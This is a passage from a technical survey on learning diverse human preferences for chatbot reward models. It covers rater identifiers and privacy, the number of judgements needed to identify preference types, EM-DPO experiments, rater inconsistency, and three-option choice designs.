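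*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains both kinds of information from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Before the conversations, participants answered demographic questions and rated how much they valued qualities such as factuality and creativity in a chatbot. After each conversation, they rated how well their favourite model had done on the same qualities and how much each quality had mattered to their choice. These later ratings correlated only weakly with the survey answers. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may partly explain this. Even so, the weak correlation is a reason to collect linked judgements as well as asking people about their preferences.

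The most useful field would be the rater's actual preference type. Shirali and colleagues consider a dataset in which one rater of each type judges every pair of responses. If there are two types, whose reward differences between X and Y are +1 and −3, both raters choose X with probability 0.035 and both choose Y with probability 0.256. The ratio of these probabilities is e⁻². Its logarithm, −2, is the sum of the two reward differences, so dividing it by the number of types gives the correct average of −1.

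They tested this method on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations with pairs of chatbot responses, after replacing the original labels with those of three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. The reward model agreed with the true average reward in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for standard training on anonymous labels. However, the method discards every case in which the types disagree. They prove that, with more than three types, no consistent method that trains the chatbot directly on such data can use those cases. A developer could instead train a separate reward model for each type and average them, but this takes more computation. Demographic fields are also at best a rough guide to type, as the example of the writers shows.

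### What public datasets record

*PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, notes that few datasets have the features needed to learn individual preferences. The table below compares some widely used datasets.

| Dataset | Public information about raters | What an analyst can link |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pseudonymous identifier, demographic fields, stated preferences, self-written profile | All of a rater's scores |
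| MultiPref | Rater identity, and whether the rater is an expert | A rater's judgements on different prompts |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Up to three individual scores per comparison | Different raters' scores for the same comparison |
| HH-RLHF | None | Nothing |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 release of 33,000 conversations | Anonymised user number | Judgements under the same number |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 release of 57,477 votes | None | Nothing |

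MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons with four judgements each, from a pool of 227 raters, so the average rater gave about 184 judgements. *ResponseRank* (2025), which groups judgements by rater, warns that a uniform random sample of comparisons could leave very few judgements per rater, or even just one. An analyst who needs a smaller dataset can avoid this by sampling raters and keeping all of their judgements.

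Cleaning the data can do similar damage. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) had three to five people judge each comparison and kept the three judgements that agreed most closely about the strength of the preference. This makes sense if disagreement is mostly error. But if five raters could only answer X or Y, at least three would always agree, and the filter would make every split look unanimous. The actual scale has more than two levels, which weakens the effect. Still, anyone looking for preference types would want the judgements that the filter removed, and adding rater identifiers afterwards would not restore them.

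### When different raters see different prompts

Linked judgements can be misleading if a rater's type is related to the prompts she sees. Suppose all raters have the same preferences and want blunt comments on code but gentle comments on poetry. Their weight on bluntness is +2 for code and −2 for poetry. Half of them are programmers who only see prompts about code, and half are poets who only see prompts about poetry. The probability that a rater chooses the blunter response twice is 0.395, the same as in the split population, even though these raters all agree with each other.

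Recording the prompts would let the analyst see that answers depend on the topic, but not whether poets would also want blunt comments on code, because no poet was asked about code. If the designer assigned two prompts to each rater at random, the joint probability would be 0.25 in this population, but still 0.395 in a population of raters who always wanted blunt or always wanted gentle comments.

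In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts. Kirk and colleagues grouped the opening prompts into 22 topics and found some significant associations between a participant's identity and choice of topic, but people from diverse backgrounds contributed to every topic. The confounding is therefore probably partial. Later turns have a subtler form of confounding. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant's favourite supplied all later responses, so the responses people saw depended on their earlier judgements. An analyst can avoid this second problem by using only the opening turn.

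MultiPref has a related difficulty because its experts hold a graduate degree in the relevant field. If a chemist judges chemistry answers differently from how a historian judges history answers, the difference may come from the rater or from the subject. Matching experts to topics is sensible if the goal is accurate judgements. To study differences between raters as well, the designer could give each expert some randomly chosen prompts from outside her field.

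The same issue arises when an algorithm decides whom to ask. Liu and colleagues review methods that send each comparison to the rater whose answer should be most informative. If those decisions depend only on answers already recorded, an analyst can still fit a full statistical model by maximum likelihood. But simple frequencies, such as the share of raters who choose X twice, may be biased, so the designer should save the assignment rule and the order of the questions.

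### Keeping the links without exposing the raters

Linking judgements also makes it easier to recognise a rater. One prompt might mention night shifts at a particular hospital, and another might ask about a child's rare illness. Neither reveals much alone, but if both carry the same identifier, a colleague could recognise the rater and then read her other conversations, including her judgements about religion or abortion.

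Demographic fields add to the risk that a rater can be identified. About 600 of PRISM's 1,500 participants belong to the census-matched British and American samples, and the other 900 or so cover the rest of the world. A combination of age, religion and country of birth could easily match only one of those 900.

Kirk and colleagues obtained ethics board approval and informed consent from participants. Every demographic question had a "Prefer not to say" option, and the instructions for the self-written profile asked people to leave out names and addresses. Raters who agree to judge a few responses have not necessarily agreed to a public record of all their judgements, so they should know before they start that their judgements will be linked. An identifier also benefits raters, because the data holder can use it to find and delete their judgements on request.

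A random number is a safer rater ID than a crowdworking account number or a scrambled version of one, because anybody who has a list of account numbers and knows the scrambling method can scramble the list and look for matches. The data holder should store the key to the random numbers separately from the judgements, and use new numbers for each dataset so that outsiders cannot use them to join datasets. The data holder can also group exact ages and small countries into broad categories, and share the full demographic table only with researchers who accept restrictions on its use. Assigning prompts to raters also protects privacy, because people then disclose less about their own lives, and it reduces confounding.

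The two-comparison theorem suggests a stronger safeguard. If pairs of judgements are enough, the data holder can divide a rater's 100 judgements into 50 pairs and give each pair its own identifier. Analysts could still estimate joint probabilities, and nobody outside could use the identifiers to reconstruct the rater's full history, although identifying details in the prompts might still link some pairs. But analysts could not use the public data to model an individual rater's preferences or calculate correct standard errors, because they would not know which pairs came from the same person. The data holder still has the original identifiers and can publish standard errors for the main estimates.

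## How many judgements each rater gives, and on which items

A rater identifier is useful only when the rater gives several judgements. After the first, the designer can repeat the question to measure the rater's inconsistency, or ask a new one to help identify her type. Suppose a rater compares the blunt response X with the in-between response Y on Monday. If she sees the same pair on Thursday and chooses differently, the designer learns that her answers are partly random. If she instead compares a long response with a short one on Thursday, the designer learns something new about her taste, but cannot tell whether either answer was a slip. In principle, either approach can reveal the mix of types in a population, but they require different numbers of judgements per rater.

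### Repeating the same question

Suppose there are k types of rater, and a rater of type h chooses X over Y with probability p_h. Each rater compares the two N times, and her answers are independent once her type is fixed. The only information in her answers is then the number of times she chose X. Across all raters, this number follows a mixture of k binomial distributions, one for each type.

There are 2k − 1 unknowns: k probabilities and k − 1 population shares, since the last share is whatever remains. A rater can choose X anywhere from 0 to N times, and the frequencies of these N + 1 outcomes add up to 100%, so the data provide N independent equations. Each rater must therefore answer at least 2k − 1 times. Teicher and Blischke proved in the 1960s that 2k − 1 answers are also enough if no two types have the same probability (recounted in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture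 Models with Grouped Samples*, 2022, and *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, 2015).

With two types, the unknowns are p₁, p₂ and the first type's share w. Two answers per rater give only two independent equations:

P(X both times) = w p₁² + (1 − w) p₂²

P(X once) = 2w p₁(1 − p₁) + 2(1 − w) p₂(1 − p₂).

In the split population, half the raters choose X 88% of the time and half choose it 12% of the time. In an uneven population, 60% of raters choose X 81% of the time and 40% choose it 3% of the time. The table shows how often a rater would choose X in each population.

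| Times a rater chooses X | Split population | Uneven population |
|---|---|---|
| Asked twice: 2 | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| Asked twice: 1 | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| Asked twice: 0 | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| Asked three times: 3 | 34.3% | 32.0% |
| Asked three times: 2 | 15.7% | 22.5% |
| Asked three times: 1 | 15.7% | 9.0% |
| Asked three times: 0 | 34.3% | 36.5% |

Two answers per rater determine the mean and variance of the choice probability across raters, which are the same in both populations. A third answer per rater also determines the skewness, which differs between the two populations.

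*Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) reports a simulation with two types of people, whose response probabilities were 27% and 82%, and 500 answers in total. When 100 people answered five times each, the estimates clustered around the true values. When 250 people answered twice each, the estimates were scattered along a curve of solutions that fitted equally well. Adding more people who answered twice each would not have helped, because every point on the curve predicts the same data.

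The rule also assumes that the analyst knows the number of types, or at least an upper limit. The previous section described a population in which 59% of raters have weights of +6 or −6, in equal numbers, and the rest are indifferent. Even three answers per rater about X and Y would not distinguish this population from the split population, since both are symmetrical and so have no skewness. A fourth answer would, because 16% of raters would choose X twice and Y twice, compared with 7% in the split population. An analyst who wants to allow for any mixture of up to three types needs five answers from each rater.

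### Asking different questions

Asking each rater one question five times gives five independent equations, while asking five different two-way questions gives 31, one fewer than the 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of answers. Different questions also add unknowns, because each type has a separate probability for each question. Statisticians call this a latent-class model. It assumes that a rater's answers are independent once her type is fixed, but nothing else about how a type's answers to different questions are related.

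Two questions per rater are not enough to separate two types, because there are five unknowns (four probabilities and one share) but only three independent equations. With three questions, there are seven unknowns and seven equations. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) prove in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* that the mixture is then generically identifiable. Their proof uses Kruskal's theorem about three-way tables, so the requirement is often described as needing three "views" of each rater.

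Each type's answer probabilities for a question form one row of that question's matrix. The question's Kruskal rank is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent. By Kruskal's theorem, the solution is unique if the Kruskal ranks of the three questions add up to at least 2k + 2, where k is the number of types.

For two types the threshold is 6. A two-way question scores 2 if the types answer it with different probabilities and 1 if they don't, so the types must differ on all three questions. If the third question is about an obvious factual error that both types reject equally often, the total is 5 and the design is no better than asking two questions.

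With more types, the analyst can combine questions into three groups and treat each group as a single question. For example, with four types and five two-way questions, the analyst can form two pairs and leave the fifth question on its own. Each pair has four possible combinations of answers and typically scores 4, and the fifth question scores 2. The total is 10, exactly the threshold for four types. In general, Allman and colleagues show that 2⌈log₂ k⌉ + 1 two-way questions are enough for k types at almost all parameter values, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

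| Number of types | Repeats of one question needed | Different two-way questions that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 8 | 15 | 7 |
| 16 | 31 | 9 |

Having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution. Allman and colleagues cite an example by Goodman with three types and four questions, each with two possible answers. It has 15 equations for 14 unknowns, but enough of the equations are redundant that infinitely many solutions fit the data.

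### Why two comparisons can be enough under a linear model

Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater are enough to identify any distribution of weight vectors, even one with infinitely many types. This is consistent with the three-view condition because their model connects the answers to different questions. Each new question adds k unknown probabilities to a latent-class model but none to a linear model, where a rater's weights already determine how likely she is to choose either response in any pair.

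The uneven population shows how much the result depends on this assumption. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater who chooses X over Y 81% of the time has a weight of about +1.5 on bluntness, and one who does so 3% of the time has a weight of about −3.4. Those weights imply that X beats the gentle response Z in 57% of comparisons, compared with 50% in the split population, so comparing X with Z makes the two populations easy to tell apart. A latent-class model allows any probabilities for X against Z, so the analyst could adjust them to fit whatever the data showed.

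The linear model is also more practical when raters see different prompts. The latent-class results rely on many raters answering the same three or more questions. With the linear model, each rater's two comparisons can be about any pairs, as long as the features capture what raters care about. If a feature is missing, the analyst loses this advantage and may also get the wrong distribution. Three or more judgements per rater would at least allow some checks, such as whether the model predicts how often a rater chooses the blunter response three times in a row.

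### How quickly a rater's type becomes known

A developer can identify the mix of types in a population without knowing who belongs to which type, but needs to know each person's type to offer a blunt mode to the right people. Suppose two equally common types have opposite tastes, and the developer assigns each rater to the type that matches most of her answers about X and Y. The table shows how often this assignment would be wrong.

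| Judgements per rater | Weights of +2 and −2 (choice probabilities 88% and 12%) | Weights of +0.5 and −0.5 (62% and 38%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 38% |
| 3 | 4% | 32% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 28% |

With the weaker preferences, more than 40 judgements are necessary to bring the error below 5%.

The choice of question can matter more than the number of judgements. X and Z differ twice as much in bluntness as X and Y. If the types' weights on bluntness are +0.5 and −0.5, classifying raters by a single comparison of X and Z puts 27% of them in the wrong type, slightly fewer than five comparisons of X and Y would. A question on which the types agree doesn't help tell them apart, however many times a rater answers it.

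The number of answers needed to identify a rater's type also depends on how common each type is. With weights of +2 and −2, each answer about X and Y multiplies the odds that the rater belongs to the type that more often gives that answer by e², about 7.4. If only 10% of raters prefer gentle comments, a rater who chooses the gentler response once has a 45% probability of belonging to the gentle type. If she chooses it twice, the probability rises to 86%.

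Assigning each rater to a type and then counting the types can bias the estimated share of each type. Suppose 70% of raters have a weight of +0.5 and 30% have a weight of −0.5. Classifying each rater by the majority of five judgements would put only 59% in the larger group, because it would misplace 28% of each type, moving more raters out of the larger group than into it. An analyst can avoid this bias by treating membership as a probability.

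### Sorting raters and training chatbots with EM-DPO

Chidambaram and colleagues do this in EM-DPO, the algorithm behind the personality simulation described earlier. It combines DPO with expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting models with hidden categories. EM-DPO starts with k copies of a chatbot, one for each type, and gives each type an equal share of the population. It then alternates between two steps.

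In the expectation step, it calculates the probability γ that each rater belongs to each type. For rater i and type h,

γ(i, h) = w_h × P_h(i's answers) / [sum of w_l × P_l(i's answers) over all types l],

where w_h is the current estimate of the type's share. P_h(i's answers) is the product of the probabilities of all the rater's choices, according to the rewards implied by copy h. In the maximisation step, the new share of each type is the average of its γ values across raters. The algorithm then trains each copy with DPO on everyone's judgements, weighted by γ.

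Suppose the two copies currently match the two types in the split population, and a rater chooses the blunt response twice and the gentle one once. Her γ is 0.88 for the blunt type and 0.12 for the gentle type. All three of her judgements, including the gentle one, then count with those weights in training the blunt and gentle copies, respectively. If she had chosen the blunt response all three times, her weight for the blunt copy would be 0.998.

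The formula for γ leaves out the probability that a rater sees particular prompts. This is valid if prompts are unrelated to types, because the probability then cancels out. It would not cancel for the programmers and poets in the previous section, whose prompts reveal which group they belong to.

EM can also converge to a poor solution. If all the copies started out identical, each rater's γ values would all be equal, so the copies would receive the same training and never specialise. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore begin by clustering the raters with K-means, and acknowledge that the result depends on the starting point.

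One experiment tested the algorithm on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of national survey results on topics such as politics and religion. It simulated 1,500 raters for training and 400 for testing, from four countries. Each rater answered 32 questions, which gave 48,000 training comparisons. For each question, the simulation drew the preferred answer from the survey results for the rater's country and picked the rejected answer at random. The test questions were rephrased versions of the training questions. The algorithm was not given the raters' countries.

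The table shows how accurately the trained models predicted choices in each country. For methods that trained several models, it shows the accuracy of the best one for that country.

| Country (share of raters) | One DPO model | K-means, then DPO | EM-DPO | DPO with countries known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (15%) | 68.1% | 70.2% | 71.0% | 70.3% |
| Indonesia (20%) | 73.2% | 71.8% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
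| Mexico (30%) | 75.4% | 74.7% | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| Pakistan (35%) | 75.4% | 76.5% | 76.7% | 77.9% |

EM-DPO did better than a single model in Britain and Pakistan and worse in Indonesia and Mexico. It averaged 73.5% across countries, against 73.0% for the single model. If each figure was calculated from the 256 evaluation examples in the paper's list of settings, its standard error is nearly 3 percentage points, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

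The reward margin is the gap between the rewards a model implies for the preferred and rejected answers. In every country, EM-DPO's margin was 29–39% larger than the single model's, and it was also larger than the margin when the countries were known. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may have found further structure within countries, but the simulation drew every answer independently from national results, so raters from the same country had no lasting differences to find. A larger margin shows only that a model is more confident, and the accuracies give little sign that the confidence was justified.

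The researchers did not vary the number of questions per rater, so the experiment does not show whether 32 was more than enough or too few. They chose the number of types by trying several values on validation data. Reward margins peaked at four types or rose only slightly beyond that, while accuracy showed no clear trend.

### Learning one person's full set of weights

A developer might instead want to estimate each rater's own weights without assuming types. Suppose she answers m questions, and Δ_j is the difference between the features of the two responses in question j. The Bradley–Terry model gives one linear equation for each question:

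β · Δ_j = log[P_j / (1 − P_j)],

where P_j is the probability that she chooses the first response. Chidambaram and colleagues show that these equations determine her weight vector β if the matrix with rows Δ₁, …, Δ_m has full rank. In other words, the questions must include as many linearly independent comparisons as there are features.

If the blunter response is also longer by the same proportion in every pair, the answers depend only on a combination of the rater's weights on bluntness and length. A thousand such pairs would not separate the two weights, but adding one pair that differs only in length would.

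Estimating each rater's preferences separately takes many judgements per rater when the reward model has many weights. A language model with 7 billion parameters often represents a text with about 4,000 numbers. If the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, identifying one person's weights takes about 4,000 different comparisons. In MultiPref, the average rater gave 184 judgements.

Even that number assumes that the analyst knows every P_j exactly, but a single answer shows only which response the rater chose. To estimate a weight of 0.5 on bluntness with a standard error of 0.2, a rater would have to compare pairs like X and Y about 106 times. Ten features would require roughly 1,000 judgements if each pair varied only one feature. Varying several features at once can reduce the total, but never below one comparison per feature. Assuming that raters fall into a few shared types makes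 the problem much easier, because the analyst can learn each type's rewards from many people and then needs only enough answers from each person to tell which type that person resembles.

### How often raters contradict themselves

All these calculations depend on how random a rater's answers are, and only repeated questions measure this directly. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people prefer chatbot responses that use personal information about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They repeated their choice in 74% of the cases where they had originally called a response "much better" and 59% of those where they had called it "slightly better".

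If raters could only choose one response or the other, we would expect 68% agreement from people who choose their favourite 80% of the time. The 80% figure probably understates the raters' consistency, because the scale also had an "about the same" option, and a move to that option counted as disagreement. The sample is also small. The gap between "much" and "slightly" is in the direction that the Bradley–Terry model predicts, but it is only about 1.4 standard errors.

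Decades of survey research show that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or construct an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use this research to argue that many judgements in preference datasets are made the same way, and that developers should check whether people have stable preferences before deciding how to combine them.

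The evidence comes from PRISM and from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Both use scales of roughly 0 to 100. In PRISM, when the same person rated two pieces of very similar content, the scores were at least 15 points apart in 20% of pairs. The rate for the median rater was 56%, which suggests that people with many such pairs were more consistent. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

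In PluriHarms, a rater's scores for two similar prompts were at least 15 points apart in 36% of cases. This figure overstates the inconsistency, because in four of the seven pairs one prompt was more harmful and a careful rater should have scored the two differently. For the three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, the scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%.

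The researchers also classified 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had given different scores to identical responses to the same prompt. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference, 14 an opinion constructed on the spot, four a misunderstanding or lack of attention, and only one a genuine but unsettled view. These proportions do not show how common such judgements are, because the researchers selected cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. The classification also relied partly on whether a preference about the content seemed plausible, which helps explain why all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges were classified as reflecting no real preference.

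A change in score is weaker evidence of inconsistency than a reversed choice. A rater who scores every response 20 points lower on a bad day still has the same favourite. PRISM raters also saw several responses to their opening prompt, and may have scored a greeting lower when it appeared beside a better one.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that ratings were much more stable when people judged how similar two responses were. On a five-point scale, every repeated rating was within one point of the original, even after a long delay and with the two responses shown in reverse order. Random ratings would be that close only about half the time. Similarity is probably easier to judge consistently than preference, so raters' consistency on one task is a poor guide to their consistency on another.

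Removing inconsistent raters can also remove a preference type. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, which they interpret as evidence that inconsistency biases the results. Part of the difference in scores could also arise because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, removing these raters would change which opinions the dataset represents, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would improve a reward model.

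### What agreement says about effort

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose using repeated questions to monitor raters. In their model, a rater pays attention to a question with probability η and otherwise answers at random. Even when she pays attention, her second answer differs from her first with probability δ/2. She therefore gives the same answer twice with probability

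½ + η(1 − δ)/2.

Checking a rater's answers against an expert's can mislead, because the two may have different tastes. For three of the four preference datasets they examined, Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that an expert would have to inspect between 100 and 500 judgements to assess one rater reliably.

Measuring an individual rater's consistency also takes many repeated questions. Suppose δ is 0.1, and a company wants to distinguish raters who always pay attention from those who do so 80% of the time. The first group would repeat their answers 95% of the time and the second group 86%. To misclassify only about 5% of each group, the company would need roughly 100 repeated questions per rater. Measuring the average consistency of a large group takes only one or two per rater.

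The agreement rate also depends only on the product η(1 − δ), so a rate of 68% would fit both a rater who pays attention to 36% of questions and never changes her mind and one who always pays attention but often changes her mind. Liu, Wang and colleagues deal with this by assuming that δ is small and the same for every question. But a careful rater who finds two responses almost equally good will often change her answer, so a company that chose close pairs for its checks could penalise careful raters. Pairs with a clear difference would make a fairer test, although someone who always picked the longer response without reading either would still pass.

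### Memory, fatigue and learning

The 2k − 1 rule and the three-view condition both require a rater's answers to be independent given her type. Raters who remember and repeat their earlier answers violate this assumption. Suppose every rater is indifferent between X and Y, but 58% of the time they remember their first answer and repeat it. They would then give the same answer twice 79% of the time, exactly as in the split population. An analyst who ignored memory would wrongly infer that there were two strongly opposed types.

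One response is to model the dependence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) does this for repeated judgements by language models, using a beta-binomial distribution, which allows repeats to be correlated. With two types, adding one shared correlation parameter raises the number of unknowns from three to four, so a rater must answer at least four times instead of three.

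Reversing the display order when a pair is repeated also helps detect raters who choose by position. Someone who always clicks on the left-hand response will look perfectly consistent if the order stays the same, but will contradict herself every time if it is reversed.

Fatigue makes later answers more random. If everyone tires at the same rate, the analyst can allow for this by recording each question's position in the session. If some people tire faster, their later answers will all be noisier, and a model with fixed types may classify them as a group with weak preferences. Allman and colleagues study a related case in which people switch between hidden states, such as alert and tired, with fixed probabilities. For questions with two possible answers and k hidden states, 2k − 1 consecutive answers (three for two states) are enough to identify the model for almost all parameter values.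 However, they assume that the proportion of people in each state stays constant, which is unlikely in a long session, as more people tire. Short sessions and a random question order reduce the problem.

Raters may also learn. Someone who has read 50 comments on short stories may notice weaknesses that she missed at first, or find that she dislikes bluntness more than she thought. Her early and late answers then reflect different weights, and a model with fixed types will treat the change as noise.

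When a rater judges the same pair twice, a short delay makes it easier to remember the first answer, but a long delay leaves more time for learning to change the rater's preferences. The designer could vary the delay at random and measure how agreement between the two answers changes. The designer could also wait ten minutes, then ask some raters about the same pair and others about a new pair with a similar difference in bluntness. If the first group is more consistent, memory is a likely reason, although raters may also care more about the difference in one pair than in the other.

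## Choices and rankings over three or more responses

Two answers linked to the same rater can reveal a divided population because they tend to agree. A single answer per rater can also reveal the division if the menu has at least three responses. In the short-story example, suppose each rater sees the blunt response X, the in-between response Y and the gentle response Z, and picks a favourite. For a rater with a weight of +2 on bluntness, exp(r) is 7.39 for X, 1 for Y and 0.14 for Z, so she picks X with probability 7.39 / 8.52, or 87%.

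| Favourite | Raters with weight +2 | Raters with weight −2 | Split population | Indifferent population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 87% | 2% | 44% | 33% |
| Y | 12% | 12% | 12% | 33% |
| Z | 2% | 87% | 44% | 33% |

Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, but Y's share of the three-way choices is almost three times as large in the indifferent one. About 20 raters, each answering once, are enough for this difference to reach two standard errors. The number is the same when the split is 51% to 49%, where anonymous pairs required about 290,000 comparisons. (Raters who tend to overlook Y would also produce these shares, a rival explanation that a later section takes up.)

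A rater with weight β picks Y with probability

P(Y) = 1 / (1 + e^β + e^−β).

The probability that a rater chooses Y, the compromise response, is the same for weights β and −β and is highest when β is zero. Raters with opposite weights cancel each other out in a pairwise comparison, but both avoid Y on the three-way menu, so Y's share shows how strong raters' preferences are, regardless of direction.

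Suppose the developer changes the bluntness of the three responses to t, 0 and −t. For small t, Y's share is approximately

1/3 − (t²/9) × average of β² + (t⁴/36) × average of β⁴.

These are the even moments that single pairwise comparisons cannot identify. An analyst can recover them one after another from how Y's share changes with t.

### The three-option theorem

Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved a general version of this result for consumer choice. Chidambaram and colleagues apply it to chatbot responses. One choice per rater from a menu of three or more identifies the whole distribution of weight vectors, even if there are infinitely many types and the dataset has no rater identifiers. The theorem assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that raters choose according to the Plackett–Luce model. It also has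 three further conditions:

- Extreme weights must be rare enough for the moments to determine the distribution. Bell curves and uniform distributions satisfy this requirement, known as the Carleman condition.
- The features of each response must vary in every direction around zero, at least by small amounts.
- A rater's weights must be unrelated to the prompts and responses that she sees.

The 44–12–44 result shows why the features have to vary. The same result would also fit a population in which 35% of raters are indifferent and the rest are evenly divided between weights of +10 and −10. The raters with strong preferences would almost never pick Y, while a third of the indifferent raters would. But if the developer changed the bluntness of the responses to 0.1, 0 and −0.1, Y's share would be 33% in the split population and 28% in the population with indifferent raters.

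When responses differ in several features, the developer needs menus in which bluntness, length and accuracy do not always vary together. The weights raters place on these features must also be unrelated to the menus they see. This requirement can fail when raters write their own prompts, as in PRISM.

The theorem concerns identifiability and gives no sample sizes. When raters have weights of +0.5 and −0.5, Y's share is 30.7%, and distinguishing this from 33.3% takes about 1,300 raters. The signal is proportional to t² for small gaps, so halving the gaps in bluntness would require roughly sixteen times as many raters.

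One answer per rater also cannot show whether preferences are stable. If every rater wanted blunt comments on half of all days and gentle comments on the other half, the shares would again be 44%, 12% and 44%. The developer would need to link each rater's judgements from different days to tell whether raters change in this way or belong to two lasting types.

### A test with opposite personalities

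Chidambaram and colleagues also ran their personality simulation with three options per choice. The options were phrases such as "act wild and crazy", from a collection of 990 that each relate to one of five personality traits. A simulated rater's reward for a phrase depended on the rater's weight for the phrase's trait. Raters of the third personality type cared only about two traits that raters of the two opposite types ignored. Each rater made one choice, from either two or three phrases. The table shows how accurately the trained models predicted choices. Where there were several models, it uses the best one for each type.

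| Method | First type (30% of raters) | Its opposite (30%) | Third type (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model for everybody | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two phrases | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three phrases | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with the types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Menus of three helped with the opposite types, as the theory predicts. A single model could not have reached 58.4% accuracy on both, because a model that is right about one type 58% of the time should be right about its opposite only 42% of the time. EM-DPO must therefore have found at least part of the division between the types.

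On the third type, EM-DPO was more accurate with pairs than with menus of three, and the single DPO model was more accurate than both. This is probably because the opposite types' preferences cancel out in pairwise data, leaving the third type's taste as the main pattern. The difference of 1.7 points between pairs and menus of three could also be due to chance. The single model's accuracies on the opposite types should add up to 100% but add up to 104.4%, which suggests sampling errors of a couple of points.

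Average accuracy, weighted by the size of each type, was 58.0% with two phrases, 60.4% with three, and 74.4% when the types were known. So one three-way choice per rater recovered only a small part of what the developer would gain from knowing everybody's type, although by the theorem, unlimited data of this kind would identify the distribution.

### Best-of-three choices and correlated rewards

The three-option theorem requires the analyst to know the relevant features. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without features by assuming that rewards follow a multivariate normal distribution across raters. In this model, the correlated probit, each response has an average reward, and the rewards of any two responses have a correlation. A positive correlation means that raters who like one response more than the average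 rater does tend to like the other more too.

For any two responses i and j,

P(i ≻ j) = Φ((μ_i − μ_j) / s_ij),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ_i is the average reward of response i, and s_ij is the standard deviation of the reward difference across raters. With three responses, there are two differences between averages and three standard deviations to estimate. One of these five numbers is arbitrary because the scale of rewards is arbitrary, which leaves four unknowns, but the three pairs provide only three equations. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that with three or more responses, infinitely many sets of averages and correlations always fit the same pairwise win rates.

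Full rankings of three responses have six possible outcomes and so provide five independent equations. Raters do not even need to rank the responses, because the probability of any ranking follows from simpler choices:

P(X ≻ Y ≻ Z) = P(Y ≻ Z) − P(Y is the favourite of the three).

A rater who prefers Y to Z either likes Y best of the three or ranks X first, Y second and Z third. The share of raters with the ranking X, Y, Z is therefore the share who prefer Y to Z minus the share who choose Y from all three. This is 50% − 11.7% = 38.3% in the split population and 50% − 33.3% = 16.7%, or one in six, in the indifferent population. Different raters can answer the pairwise and three-way questions, as long as both groups come from the same population and adding X to the menu does not change how raters feel about Y and Z.

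A geometric proof shows that these probabilities are enough. Only differences between rewards matter, so each rater's three rewards can be drawn as a point in a plane. The lines where two rewards are equal divide the plane into six slices, one for each ranking. Once the plane is rescaled so that the cloud of raters is round, each pairwise win rate gives the distance of one line from the centre of the cloud. The ranking probabilities then give the angles between the lines, and the distances and angles together determine the averages and correlations. With more than three responses, the analyst solves each group of three and uses the pairs that groups share to put the results on the same scale.

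Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that the number of rankings needed grows with n²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of responses and ε is the permitted error. No method can do substantially better, because every pair of responses has to appear together often enough. However, their upper bound also contains the factor γ⁻²⁴, where γ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three responses. Since γ is at most 1/6, this factor is at least about 5 × 10¹⁸, so the bound shows how the requirement grows but is not useful for planning a dataset. The same two chatbot responses also rarely appear together more than a few times, so a developer would have to relate correlations to features of the text.

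In one set of experiments, a model was given a person's ranking of four items and predicted which of two other items the person would prefer. When the simulated rewards had equal averages and were strongly correlated, a probit model trained on three-way choices was right 79% of the time, while one trained on pairs was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

The gains on real data were much smaller. For people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi, the three-way probit reached 68%, compared with 65% for the pairwise probit and 66% for a logit model without correlations. On jokes and films, it did better than the pairwise probit but only about as well as the logit. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues explain that some items in these datasets are more popular than others, which a model without correlations can predict.

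Correlations mattered more for choosing a menu. For a menu of two kinds of sushi, the logit selected two types of tuna. The three-way probit paired one type of tuna with sea urchin, which divides opinion and appeals to people who are less keen on tuna. A developer choosing two chatbot modes to offer has the same problem, because two popular but similar modes may serve few more people than one.

### How long a ranking has to be

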